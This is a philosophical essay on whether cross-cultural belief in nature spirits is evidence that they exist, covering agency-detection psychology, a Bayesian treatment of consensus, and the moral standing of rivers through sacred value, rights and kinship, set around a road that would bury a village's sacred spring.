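Smith replied in 2022 that Hendricks relies on four doubtful assumptions: that a majority's opinion is evidence regardless of how the majority came to hold it, that spirits attempt to communicate at about the same rate in every age, that people are always equally able to notice them, and that few people today are animists.

Against the first, Smith argues that disbelief in spirits spread in much the same way as belief in God. Colonisers suppressed traditional religions and languages, and epidemics devastated the societies that had kept them. Someone giving up a belief under threat of death is not evidence that the belief was false. He calls this a debunking argument against disbelief, because the causes of disbelief would have produced it whether or not spirits existed.

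Smith is right about threats. If soldiers punish anyone who takes gifts to a river, people's later silence about its spirit is not evidence about the river. But he counts too much as coercion. *Invisible Intelligent Power* (2021), a blog post about the exchange, objects that he often fails to separate coercion from education and the ordinary spread of ideas. In his own example from New Zealand, many Māori converted because they thought that the settlers' impressive medicine drew its power from the cross. They were mistaken about the medicine, so their conversion is poor evidence for Christianity or against river spirits, but they were drawing a conclusion from something they had seen, not giving in to a threat.

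The reply also misses part of Hendricks's argument. He argued that real spirits would have made themselves known to more people, not that spirits are unlikely because most people reject them. Coercion can explain why parents stopped teaching their children about the river's spirit, but it doesn't explain why the spirit made so little impression on the children. If a colonial school forbade pupils to mention the river itself, they would still know it was there because they could see and touch it. A spirit may be much harder to notice than water, and people might need teaching before they could notice it. In that case, the history of conquest matters a good deal, and it weakens Hendricks's case without removing it.

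Smith's answer to the second assumption is less convincing. He suggests that the spirits may have cut off relations with people who treat nature as a resource, that they may have surrendered and gone silent, or that they may be weaker than they used to be. He also suggests that polluted rivers and vanishing lakes might be their last attempt to fight back. His answer can therefore explain a lake that survives quietly, because the spirits have given up, as well as one that dries out, because they are fighting back. The villagers' account of their spring had the same weakness.

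These explanations protect the belief from contrary evidence, but they also weaken the case for it. Smith's original argument works only if we should expect people to notice spirits that exist. If spirits may speak, withdraw in resentment, surrender or retaliate, and we can't predict which, we have little reason to expect that isolated peoples would have noticed them. Smith recognises this danger elsewhere, when he declines to argue that the spirits' reasons are simply beyond us because such a defence would be "virtually impossible to argue against". The suggestion that they have surrendered is just as hard to argue against.

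He also objects that Hendricks expects spirits to communicate as humans do, for example by a tree shouting at a man with an axe. Dogs bare their teeth to threaten, while people bare theirs when they smile, so we should expect a tree to differ from us even more. In Smith's account, people may address a tree respectfully as "grandfather", and the tree may answer by giving shelter, food or comfort. The point about dogs is fair, but a tree with no spirit also gives shelter, so the shelter is not evidence of a spirit.

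Smith's argument about the third assumption is stronger. Hendricks says that different populations are about equally exposed to nature, which is hard to believe when most people live in cities and much of the countryside grows only a few crops. Noticing a spirit might also take skill, as reading a falcon's behaviour does, and a materialist upbringing might make it harder. Hendricks accepts that a similar suggestion could be true, but says nobody has given a reason to think it likely.

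The suggestion that training and time outdoors help people notice spirits could at least be tested. If it is right, two skilled people from unconnected traditions, each taken separately around an unfamiliar valley, should tend to pick out the same pools and stones, and do so more often than they would just because those places look unusual. Without such a result, both sides can appeal to upbringing equally well, because a child could miss a real spirit after learning that rivers are only water, or sense one that isn't there after learning that rivers are persons.

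Finally, Smith withdraws his 2020 assumption that animism is now rare. He points to young children, who often treat objects as having wills, and to the many Christians and Muslims who believe in angels, demons or possession. *Invisible Intelligent Power* agrees that belief in nature spirits is common, citing Icelanders with detailed ideas about elves. Hendricks accepted Smith's assumption without checking it. Green finds a similar fault in debates about God's hiddenness, where philosophers make strong claims with little evidence about who believes what. He also doubts there is a sharp line between believing in God and not believing.

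If many people believe in nature spirits, there is less disbelief for Hendricks to use as evidence. But Smith's count includes many beliefs that have nothing to do with rivers. A person who fears demons may think that a stream is only water, and Smith even lists the view that a foetus is a person among animist ideas. Smith also can't rely fully on both of his defences, because the more people still believe in spirits, the less disbelief there is for coercion to explain.

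Neither philosopher proves his main claim. Hendricks argues that modern disbelief cancels the older agreement, but conquest and city life explain some of that disbelief. The agreement may also fail to make spirits probable, as Smith claims it does, because the societies may not have formed their beliefs independently and those beliefs may not be about spirits.

### How much independence is worth

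Smith dismisses converts because they did not reach their beliefs independently. Linda Zagzebski, who defends a common consent argument for God, accepts that independent agreement is stronger evidence than agreement spread by word of mouth or indoctrination, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the weaker kind can still be worth something. Braddock repeats an example from Thomas Kelly, in which a woman who expects the recycling to be collected tomorrow sees that 90% of her neighbours have put their bins out today. She should change her mind, even though some of them probably copied the house next door.

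Jennifer Lackey goes further in this direction. Smith cites her as arguing that independence is relatively unimportant, and remarks that Hendricks could have used her work. The bins example suggests one reason to agree with her, since a neighbour who follows the others but glances at the calendar first adds some evidence of her own. A convert who has thought hard about what the missionary said may also add some evidence.

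If dependent agreement counts as evidence, belief in God regains some support from its billions of believers, and modern disbelief in spirits regains some from everyone who has considered river spirits and rejected them. Smith's argument benefits too, because an animist who inherited a belief may have checked it against a lifetime on the river. But Smith can't hold converts to a strict standard and animists to a lenient one. If only independent agreement counts, the 33 societies might amount to a single piece of evidence if they all inherited animism from one ancestor.

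Braddock says that numbers, expertise and independence all affect how strong agreement is as evidence, and that they can conflict. He points out that if 90% of people believed in creationism, this would not be good evidence for it, because the scientists who study the question disagree. Expertise is especially hard to judge in the case of spirits. The experts on a river's spirit might be the elders who have dealt with it all their lives, or the hydrologists, or there might be no experts. We usually identify experts by checking how often they are right, but there is no agreed way to check claims about spirits.

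*Invisible Intelligent Power* makes the more basic objection that Smith and Hendricks both misunderstand the traditional argument. Its defenders thought that individuals each reason badly in their own ways, and that these individual errors matter less across the whole population. They concluded that a widely shared belief was reasonable to hold, or in stronger versions so reasonable as to be morally certain. They did not usually treat people as witnesses whose numbers make a conclusion probable. This account may be historically right, but the difficulty remains, because looking at more human reasoners will not reveal any bias they all share.

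The post also suggests that the argument would be better if it were about what David Hume called "invisible intelligent power", which covers gods, ghosts, elves and river spirits. Far more people have believed in some such power than in any particular kind, and they could be right that it exists but wrong about what it is. This makes the first premise much easier to defend, but it makes the conclusion less useful to the road authority, because the power might be a god that doesn't care about springs.

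### Some rivers, or this one

Smith's narrower conclusion is only that some rivers, rocks, mountains and trees have spirits, but the road authority has to decide about one particular spring. If one spring in a thousand had a spirit, Smith would be right that some springs have spirits, but the engineers would still have very little reason to expect one in this spring.

More agreement among isolated peoples that some rivers have spirits would not help, because each people is talking about different rivers. Siberian and Amazonian hunters have no opinion about the villagers' spring, and the villagers learned theirs from one another, so by Smith's own standard they count as one witness at most. Two unconnected peoples singling out the same place would be stronger evidence, for instance if settlers who knew nothing of the earlier inhabitants began leaving gifts at the same pool. Even then, the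 engineers should ask whether the pool has an odd colour or a strange echo that would have caught anyone's attention.

Animists also don't agree about what would harm a spirit. Peoples and colleagues recorded whether people think that natural things can influence human lives, but not what they think humans can do to those things. Smith notes that animist societies differ widely even about whether spirits die. In Malim, a traditional religion of the Batak, a spirit dissolves slowly and inevitably, while other traditions may hold that spirits last for ever. Concrete might make a spirit that dissolves end sooner but have no effect on one that lasts for ever. Even if the engineers were certain that the spring had a spirit, they would not know whether to move the road, build a bridge over the water, or ask permission and carry on.

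## Psychological explanations of animism and what they do to the evidence

Agreement among isolated peoples is good evidence for spirits only if those peoples would probably not have agreed if there were no spirits. Some psychologists think they would have agreed anyway, because people everywhere tend to see minds in their surroundings whether or not any are there. This claim is the basis of a debunking argument against animism, like the one Smith made against disbelief.

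### Boulders, bears and bets

Guthrie's argument that animism is misperception starts from how often people have to guess what they are perceiving, as when leaves rustle or a shape appears in the mist across a valley. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear wastes a little effort, but the opposite mistake could be fatal. Suppose that running away does 1 unit of harm and standing still near a real bear does 1,000. Running is then the better policy whenever the chance of a bear is above 1 in 1,000, so a hiker who runs from nine hundred boulders for every bear still does better than one who never runs.

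De Smedt and De Cruz explain that, on Guthrie's account, people make this bet unconsciously, and that it benefits hunters as well as prey. The agents who have mattered most to humans are other humans, as rivals, friends or mates, so people are especially ready to perceive something human. Guthrie thinks this is why they see faces in clouds.

The psychologist Justin Barrett turned the idea into a claim about a specialised mental mechanism, the hyperactive (or hypersensitive) agency detection device. Guthrie thinks people make sensible guesses that are sometimes wrong, whereas Barrett thinks natural selection has made the mechanism over-sensitive. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) describes two steps in his account. The device first registers that some agent is present, and people then use their ordinary ability to reason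 about minds to attribute beliefs and desires to that agent. Barrett claims only that this encourages belief in spirits, alongside other causes.

*Religion and Morality* notes that some researchers extend the device to events with no clear physical cause, which people then attribute to an agent. This broader version fits the villagers' spring better, since they need not have seen a figure in the water and might only have wondered why the spring dried up one summer.

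The debunking argument then has four steps:

1. People readily take ambiguous sights, sounds and events for the work of an agent, because overlooking real agents used to be costly.
2. This tendency would lead people to attribute minds to some rivers and mountains even if no river or mountain had one.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is little evidence for it.
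4. So the fact that people attribute minds to rivers and mountains is little evidence that any of them has one.

The bear example isn't enough to explain the second step. Mistaking a bear for a boulder is more dangerous than the reverse, so a hiker has reason to back away from a dark shape even while thinking that it is probably a boulder. The hiker will also usually find out what it was. A belief about a river spirit has to last for years, and perhaps it can because nobody can walk up to a spirit and check. De Smedt and De Cruz object that Guthrie's theory doesn't explain how momentary perceptions grow into whole systems of belief, and they think that cultural learning must be part of the explanation.

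The third step also needs care, because the same tendency helps people notice real bears and real people, so a belief isn't false just because the tendency produced it. We know that the tendency is often right about bears because a second look shows whether a bear is there, but there is no agreed way to check whether a river has a mind.

### Triangles, white noise and an empty forest

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group of 34 simply to describe the film, and all but one student described the shapes as living beings, usually people. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites the film as evidence that people strongly favour intentional agency when what they see is ambiguous. But the film was not very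 ambiguous. In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) repeat an observation by two other psychologists that Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to tell a story.

Maij and colleagues ran a better test of false alarms. Their participants watched clips of shapes that moved as if they had intentions, mechanically, or at random. They reported intention in 96% of the first kind of clip, 55% of the random ones and 10% of the mechanical ones. Random movement therefore misled people far more often than regular movement did. Habian's argument about the moon relied on a similar rule.

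Maij and colleagues ran six experiments, with 233 participants in all, to test Barrett's prediction that threat would make the agency-detection device more sensitive. In the first experiment, participants saw a picture for half a second, either of something threatening, such as a snake or a gun, or of something exciting, such as a skydiver, and then a two-second clip of white dots. In half the clips, twelve of the dots traced the joints of a walking person, and in the other half the same dots were out of place. In the last experiment, participants explored a dark basement or a desert in virtual reality while they listened for a voice speaking a number through white noise. The basement raised average anxiety from 1.80 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, but it did not make people more inclined to report a voice.

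Frightening participants did not increase false detection in any of the experiments. In those on human figures and voices, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there, and Maij and colleagues concluded that "hypersensitive" was the wrong word. Even so, across all the experiments, participants reported an agent or an intention in 26% of the trials that contained none.

These results are weaker evidence against Barrett than they look, because a photograph of a snake doesn't give anyone a reason to expect a person among dots. Some attempts to frighten participants also failed. In one experiment, the comparison pictures, which included a dirty toilet and a cockroach, made participants as anxious as the pictures of guns and lions did.

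Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen therefore made the possible agents themselves the threat. They sent Czech and Slovak adults through a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and asked them to press a button whenever they detected one of the "beings" said to live there. They told some participants that the beings were hostile and others that they were neutral, but the forest contained no beings. Among the 199 participants included in the analysis, those who expected hostile beings pressed 4.9 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and a further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. More anxious participants pressed more often, though thinking that beings were nearby may also have made them anxious.

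About 65% of participants pressed at least once. Most reports involved sounds, and some people had mistaken their own virtual footsteps for someone else's. This confusion about footsteps fits a rival explanation in *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self*, which traces the sense of an invisible presence to conflicting signals from a person's own body. Religious and supernatural belief did not predict who pressed, but few participants held such beliefs.

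### Expecting company

Andersen (2019), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, observed that experiments had failed to support some of the most common predictions about agency detection. He proposed instead that the brain detects agents by combining a person's expectations with information from the senses, without a special device for the task. It relies more on expectation when the senses provide little information. People learn from their religions where and when to expect spirits, often in dim or smoky places. In an earlier experiment, set in a virtual forest that was also empty, participants who expected many beings detected more than those who expected few.

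Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested this with walking figures made of dots. They told 74 participants that a person would appear in either 75% or 25% of the clips, when the true figure was 50%. Those who expected more walkers were more inclined to say they saw one, especially in the noisiest clips. The 26 participants who had guessed the study's purpose by the halfway point showed almost no effect, which counts against the suspicion that the others were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Scores on a supernatural belief questionnaire did not by themselves predict the bias.

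Low expectations also led people to miss walkers who were there. This somewhat supports Smith's suggestion that a materialist upbringing could make people miss spirits, although the experiment can't show whether spirits exist.

If Andersen is right, a villager's encounter with the being in the spring is weak evidence that it exists, because someone who grew up hearing about the being would be likely to sense it on a misty evening whether or not it was there. But the expectation also needs explaining, and his theory explains how a belief persists within one people better than it explains why peoples who never met came to share it. A built-in bias would explain that convergence more easily, but the experiments support such a bias less well than they support the effect of expectation.

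Even so, people need not be hypersensitive for most societies to end up believing in spirits. Someone with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any night has about a 97% chance of at least one in a year. For the belief to take hold, a community needs only a few memorable, unexplained false alarms that are widely retold.

### Children and pointy rocks

The things children consider alive or conscious could show what people believe before their culture has taught them much. In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about which things were alive and which were conscious, and described four stages. At first, children count anything active or useful as alive or conscious. From about the age of six, they count whatever moves, including a bicycle. From about eight, they count only things that move by themselves, such as the wind, and from about eleven only animals, or animals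 and plants. Piaget considered the earlier answers a confusion that children grow out of.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 1985 that attributions of agency to inanimate things fall markedly between the ages of three and five, much earlier than Piaget thought. The entry adds that children do not learn the tendency from their caregivers. De Smedt and De Cruz point out that the tendency can persist into adulthood, citing work on adults in China and on people with doctorates in the sciences and humanities, some of whom see the natural world as a living being with purposes.

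In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), Deborah Kelemen studied a related habit, explaining natural objects by their purpose. She asked American schoolchildren and adults to choose between explanations of a rock's shape. Adults preferred a physical explanation, such as bits of material piling up over a long time. Children often preferred a purpose, such as stopping animals from sitting on the rock. This preference is little evidence that they attribute minds to rocks, since a child can think that a rock is pointy for a reason without thinking that the rock knows it. It could lead a child to believe in a creator as easily as in a spirit in the rock.

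Writers disagree about whether growing out of animism is a correction or a loss. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that maturity corrects a naive view. In 1989 David Kennedy asked whether children might have an insight into nature that adults lose when they learn "to read soul out of nature". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports Kennedy, remarking that people who call the change a correction seem to assume naturalism is true.

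For some objects they don't need to assume that. If a child stops thinking her bicycle is sulking after somebody oils the chain, she has learned something about bicycles. Kennedy's question is harder to dismiss for rivers, because children usually change their minds about them without making such a discovery. But anyone who thinks young children have an insight into rivers has to explain why we should trust them about rivers and not about bicycles.

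Adult animism is also more than uncorrected childhood animism. Hallowell's old Ojibwe man considered only some stones alive, while Piaget's youngest children were far less selective. Margaret Mead reported in 1932 that Manus children, in what is now Papua New Guinea, showed little spontaneous animism, although the adults around them believed in spirits. If she was right, children there acquired the belief as they grew up. Childhood animism may make belief in spirits easier to learn, but it does not explain who ends up believing.

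### Ngöbe judgements about plants

The debunking argument treats attributions as something people add to what they observe. bethany ojalehto, Douglas Medin and Salino García questioned this in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2017), which compared the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama, with American college students. Both groups predicted that plants would act in goal-directed ways, but the Ngöbe were more likely to credit plants with capacities for intentional action. The Ngöbe were also more likely to expect plants to communicate with each other and favour their relatives, social behaviour that botanists had only recently described.

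The researchers argue that the Ngöbe infer agency from how living things interact, so their attributions partly follow observation and ecological reasoning. The Ngöbe's answers do not look like false alarms from a device that mistakes rustling leaves for a predator. De Smedt and De Cruz describe similarly detailed knowledge among the Rarámuri, who count plants as kin. The Rarámuri know when particular plants flower, what shape the berries may take and how one species depends on another. They also selectively burn patches of oak, grow beans there and then let the vegetation return, which keeps the soil from wearing out.

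Still, a comparison between the Ngöbe and college students can't easily separate the effect of culture from the effect of living close to plants. Someone who correctly predicts that a plant will signal to its neighbours may also be wrong to think it has a mind. The researchers think that agency, as the Ngöbe understand it, depends on relations and communication rather than on having a mind. If so, the debunking argument doesn't apply to Ngöbe attributions of agency, but those attributions also aren't evidence that plants have minds, still less that springs do.

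The findings do show that the causes of an attribution can differ from case to case. The engineers should therefore ask what the villagers noticed about the spring, rather than assume that a general theory of spirits already explains it.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Bayes' rule shows how much all this matters to the argument from agreement. It describes how a reasonable person should change their confidence when new evidence arrives, and its simplest form uses odds:

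**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. When several pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that some natural things have spirits, then learns that all 33 societies in a sample believe they do. All the figures in this example are invented. Each society has a 0.9 chance of believing in spirits if they exist and a 0.6 chance if they don't, and the societies form their beliefs independently. Each society's belief therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. One such belief is weak evidence, but all 33 together multiply the odds by about 650,000, which raises them to about 65 to 1 in favour of spirits.

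Now suppose that human psychology leads almost every society to believe in spirits whether or not they exist. The chance that a society believes in them is 0.98 if there are spirits and 0.95 if there are none. Each society's belief then multiplies the odds that spirits exist by only 1.03, and all 33 together multiply them by about 2.8. The odds are now about 1 to 3,600, so spirits remain very improbable.

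The figure that makes the difference is the false-positive rate, which here means the chance that a society would believe in spirits if there were none:

| Chance of belief if there are spirits | Chance of belief if there are none | Combined ratio for 33 societies | Odds of spirits, starting from 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | about 650,000 | about 65 to 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | about 11 million | about 1,100 to 1 |
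| 0.98 | 0.80 | about 810 | about 1 to 12 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | about 2.8 | about 1 to 3,600 |

No experiment has measured this rate. The button presses in the virtual forest show how often individuals sense a presence that isn't there, but not how often whole societies come to believe in spirits. We also can't compare societies where spirits exist with societies where they don't.

But a sceptic does not need to know the rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is 0.6 and a 10% chance that it is 0.95, and that it is the same for every society. If there are no spirits, the chance that all 33 societies would believe in them is about 1 in 20 million at a rate of 0.6, and about 18% at 0.95. Nearly all the probability of agreement without spirits therefore comes from the 0.95 rate, even though she thought it unlikely. With a 0.98 chance of belief if there are spirits, the combined ratio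 is about 28, and the final odds are about 1 to 360. The agreement itself becomes evidence that people are prone to this belief. Even though Barrett's device has done poorly in the laboratory, a modest chance that something else makes people equally prone to believe in spirits is enough to weaken Smith's argument greatly.

The calculation also depends on how many of the societies are independent. Even with the favourable ratio of 1.5, it takes 23 independent societies to raise odds of 1 to 10,000 above even. If shared ancestry means the 33 societies count as only five independent ones, the odds rise only to about 1 to 1,300.

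### Claims that survive debunking

None of this shows that there are no spirits. If people would believe in spirits whether or not spirits existed, their belief is little evidence either way, just as a forecaster who predicts rain every day gives no evidence about whether it will rain today. In the calculation with a combined ratio of 2.8, an engineer who starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 stays very doubtful, and a villager who starts at 10 to 1 in favour of spirits moves to 28 to 1, so neither has much reason to change their mind.

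The villager may still have other evidence, such as a record of predicting failures in the spring's flow that the engineers could not foresee. A theory of how humans detect agents would not explain that record, but the villager's long experience with the water might.

The debunking argument also does not apply to claims that are not about minds. The evidence about bears, dots and virtual forests concerns how people come to think that somebody is there, not whether the spring is sacred or whether the villagers owe it something as their ancestor. Aquinas never supposed that a saint's bone could think, so people's tendency to see faces in clouds is no objection to his reverence for it. Debunking claims like his would require different evidence, about how people come to value things and whether they would value them in the same way if they were mistaken.

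## Moral standing without a mind: sacred value and kinship

Even if the engineers somehow established that nobody lives in the spring and the water feels nothing, the villagers could still defend the spring. They could say that it is valuable in itself, as an old forest or a great painting might be, or that it is their relative and people have duties to their relatives.

### Inviolable without interests

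In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the idea of the sacred to explain what people believe about abortion. Many people think that even an early abortion is bad. They seem to mean that it harms the fetus, but Dworkin could not see how something that has never had a mental life could have interests to harm. As the London Review of Books' review explains, he offered them a more plausible view, that human life has intrinsic value even in its least developed form and its destruction is a loss like the loss of a tree or a species.

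According to Dworkin, people hold many things sacred, or inviolable, because of how they came to exist. People create paintings, while nature, or God, creates mountains, rivers, forests and animals. He observes that people protect these "in a special and more intense way because they are natural". A human life has both origins, since biology produces the body while parents, culture and the person's own choices shape the rest.

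Valuing something as sacred doesn't commit anyone to wanting more of it. People can deplore every premature death without thinking the world should contain as many people as possible. Dworkin did not wish Tintoretto had painted more pictures, though the destruction of an existing one would have appalled him. The villagers could likewise want to keep this spring without wanting any others. If the authority buried it, drilling two boreholes across the valley could not make up for the loss.

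Sacred value also comes in degrees. Dworkin measures the waste in a death by how far it frustrates what nature and people have invested in the life. This explains why most people think an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's, although the infant loses more years. For the spring, his measure would include the generations of offerings and perhaps the centuries the water took to cut through the limestone. It would also include the lives of the hospital's patients, which are sacred for the same reason. If the shorter drive would save several of them each year, Dworkin's view gives the engineers a strong reason to build.

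The measure fits a human life better than a spring. A human life has a usual course that death can cut short, but a spring has no such course, so it is hard to say what burying it would frustrate. The spring is natural, but so is the gravel under the rest of the route. The spring differs mostly in what the villagers have invested in it, and a reason based on their investment may really be a reason to respect the villagers.

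Dworkin said he was describing these convictions about art and nature, not recommending them, and allowed that they might all be "inconsistent superstitions". Everitt (1994), in a review also titled *Life's Dominion*, found the idea that a fertilised egg is sacred no less absurd than the idea that it has a right to life, and said the comparison with art only strengthened his doubts. His objection seems stronger against a single cell than against a mountain, which many people would be sorry to see levelled even if nobody would ever visit it again.

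In *Moral Horror and the Sacred*, Adams (1995) understands the sacred in terms of images of God, and moral horror as a response to their violation. He wants an account that avoids mere taboo and lets people criticise their own reactions. On his view, people can be wrong about what is sacred, because whether a thing is sacred depends on what it is like. That would make the villagers' claim serious and open to discussion, but only with engineers who believe in God.

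### Taking the villagers' word for it

An engineer who sees only a wet hole in a hillside might still wonder whether to believe the villagers who say it is sacred. People routinely accept one another's word about facts, but philosophers disagree about whether adults should do the same about values.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses what might be wrong with relying on other people's testimony about moral questions. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Relying on testimony may also damage a person's character, or people may have reason to seek moral understanding for themselves. In earlier work, Hills argued that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so. She described Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend,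 who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

Hills uses "moral understanding" to mean a set of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing conclusions. An engineer who lacked these abilities and knew only that the spring was sacred could not tell whether the stream below it was sacred too, or whether a bridge would be better than a culvert. He could also offer little explanation to a family whose drive to the hospital stayed half an hour longer, beyond saying that other people had told him it must.

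Sliwa (2012) replies in *In defense of moral testimony* that people rely on moral testimony whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple planning their wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They may know exactly how those parents would react and still be unsure whether the request is fair. They have good reason to trust the friend, because she has no stake in the money and may be better at recognising unfairness, much as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a student misses. Thinking it over again could even make the couple's judgement worse, because self-interest could influence it again.

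Sliwa's point about bias applies to both sides at the spring. The engineers have a budget and a deadline, so they should distrust their impression that the place is nothing special, but the villagers also have a lot to lose. Her point about skill favours the villagers, who have had a lifetime of practice. As with spirits, though, the engineers have no agreed way to check who is good at recognising sacred places.

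Sliwa also sets a limit. She agrees that something is wrong with what Eleanor does, but thinks the trouble is that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat. Another equally sensible friend would have told Eleanor the opposite. Sliwa compares her to someone who buys a supposed Monet, learns that distinguished experts disagree about whether it is genuine, and can't settle the question by choosing one of them.

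Whether a spring can have value of its own is controversial in the same way, so the engineers can't accept that it does just because the villagers say so. They would have better reason to take the villagers' word if they already believed that some places, such as battlefields, have this kind of value and wanted to know only whether the spring was one of them. But controversy doesn't justify dismissing the claim either, just as the owner of the disputed Monet would be foolish to treat it as worthless.

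Disagreement gives people the most reason to doubt their own view when they are equally well placed to judge. If two surveyors with the same training and instruments get different heights for a hill, each has reason to doubt their own figure. The engineers and the villagers are not equally well placed. An engineer who has visited twice and noticed nothing sacred provides little evidence that nothing sacred is there, just as a tourist who doesn't laugh at a joke in the local language provides little evidence that it isn't funny.

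The engineers would learn more from dissent among the villagers. Some people who grew up greeting the spring, and who would gain nothing from the road, might have decided after long reflection that it was only water. Their opinion should make the engineers less confident in the other villagers' view.

Hills and Sliwa may both be partly right. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony provides at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony known to be reliable. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide understanding too, if the speaker and listener work towards it together and the listener doesn't simply defer. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa adds that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding.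 An engineer who attended the offering of the first fruits with a villager willing to answer questions might therefore learn more than one who read a list of protected sites. If he remained unconvinced, his doubts would also deserve more attention than they did before he attended.

### What a river could be owed

Even if the villagers are right about the spring's value, it does not follow that anyone owes the spring anything. Someone who slashes a Tintoretto destroys something precious, but it would be strange to say that he has wronged the canvas. Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, calls the general form of this objection the no interest argument. It assumes a common theory of rights, on which a right exists to protect some interest of the one who holds it. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

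1. Only something with interests can hold rights, because its interests are what place other people under a duty to it.
2. Only something with welfare, for which things can go well or badly, has interests of this kind.
3. Only sentient things have welfare.
4. Rivers and mountains are not sentient.
5. So rivers and mountains cannot hold rights.

Williams thinks the usual replies have drawbacks. A defender of rivers could deny the fourth premise, but few philosophers or legislators outside Indigenous traditions would accept that rivers feel. She could instead deny the third by saying that having goals is enough. The plant on Williams's desk grows towards the light and draws nutrients from the soil, so poisoning it would seem to harm it even though it isn't sentient. Rivers and ecosystems are harder cases, because their apparent stability may be only a by-product of what the organisms in them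 do. Cars and radiators also have purposes, but few environmentalists want to give them rights.

In his own reply, he challenges the first premise by asking whose benefit makes an interest important enough to create a duty. On the strict reading, the interest must be important enough to its holder, regardless of whether it benefits others. This would deny rights to rivers, but also to companies, universities and states, none of which are sentient. On the looser reading, an interest can also create a duty because protecting it benefits other people. Journalists, for example, have a right to protect their sources largely because the public benefits from a free press. Rivers could then hold rights too, since their legal protection benefits many people. Critics must therefore either give up many familiar rights or accept that rivers can have rights.

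The strict reading is easier to accept than Williams suggests. He expects only the most stubborn critics to say that companies and universities have no rights, but a critic can grant them legal rights and deny only that they have moral ones. When shareholders dissolve a company, they may wrong its workers or creditors, but hardly anyone thinks they have wronged the company itself. Williams accepts the philosopher Rowan Cruft's view that the strict reading is satisfactory as an account of moral rights. His dilemma is therefore a good defence of legal rights for rivers, but it does not answer the argument against their moral standing.

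The looser reading has a difficulty too. Journalists have an interest in protecting their sources, even if that interest matters mainly because of the public. But if a river has no interests, there are none for other people to benefit from protecting. Williams can answer that companies have interests only in a thin sense, and that rivers have them in the same sense. He cites the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who said he could judge when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could judge whether the United States needed to appeal a case. This is a fair answer, but a road also needs drainage in the thin sense, and thousands of drivers would benefit if it had a right to it. The looser reading would therefore allow the authority to give rights to the road as easily as to the spring.

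Williams concedes that duties to rivers differ from duties to people. Everyone would owe Joe a duty not to torture him even in a society whose laws ignored him, because Joe's own welfare is enough to create it. People owe duties to a river only once a law or other institution establishes that the duties are owed to it. But he argues that the duty itself can exist before then. If a river has great value of its own, people may already have a duty to protect it, although they don't yet owe that duty to anyone. *Rivers, Species, Land* (2001) is similarly cautious. It draws an important moral line at sentience, but says it is too early to conclude that people may do as they like with everything beyond it.

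Dworkin's kind of value would support such a duty. The engineers would have a reason to spare the spring for its own sake, although burying it would not wrong it. The villagers could not waive this duty, because it isn't owed to them.

### Relatives

People owe duties to particular relatives, so kinship might supply someone to whom the engineers owe the duty, which sacred value does not. In Māori thought, *whakapapa*, or genealogical connection, places people in the same lines of descent as mountains, rivers and the gods, so a tribe can name a river as an ancestor. This connection carries a responsibility of care called *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The responsibility belongs to particular people and concerns particular places, so a tribe from another valley would not have the same responsibility for the river.

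Williams notes that on a Māori view, rivers and mountains also have a living and spiritual force, which he compares to sentience. But the kinship claim can hold without this force. He quotes a lead negotiator connected with Te Urewera, the forest home of the Tūhoe people, who said that the land is a parent and that it is wrong to cut up a parent and claim to own it. This would be wrong even if the parent felt nothing, just as it would be wrong to sell a dead mother's body.

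The Rarámuri count plants as kin. De Smedt and De Cruz explain this through the concept of *iwígara*, which the ethnobotanist Enrique Salmón translates as the total interconnectedness of all life in the mountains, both physical and spiritual. The Rarámuri believe that humans can be reborn in nonhuman form and other creatures as humans, so for them a plant can be family in more than a figurative sense.

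Salmón calls this outlook kincentric ecology. He writes that Indigenous people in North America know that life in any environment is viable only when humans view their surroundings as kin. If that were the only reason to treat an oak as a cousin, the case for doing so would rest on the benefit to the people who live off the land. Shared origins and rebirth could support a duty to the oak itself, but an outsider would first have to believe in them.

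Relationships other than kinship can also bring obligations to land. De Smedt and De Cruz contrast the Rarámuri with speakers of Inuktitut in the Canadian Arctic, who regard the Land, or *Nuna*, as surprising and ultimately unfathomable. They don't treat it as family, but they believe it has its own balance and that people must respect its boundaries. So a villager who doesn't believe the spring is a grandfather could still think the engineers should ask before they dig.

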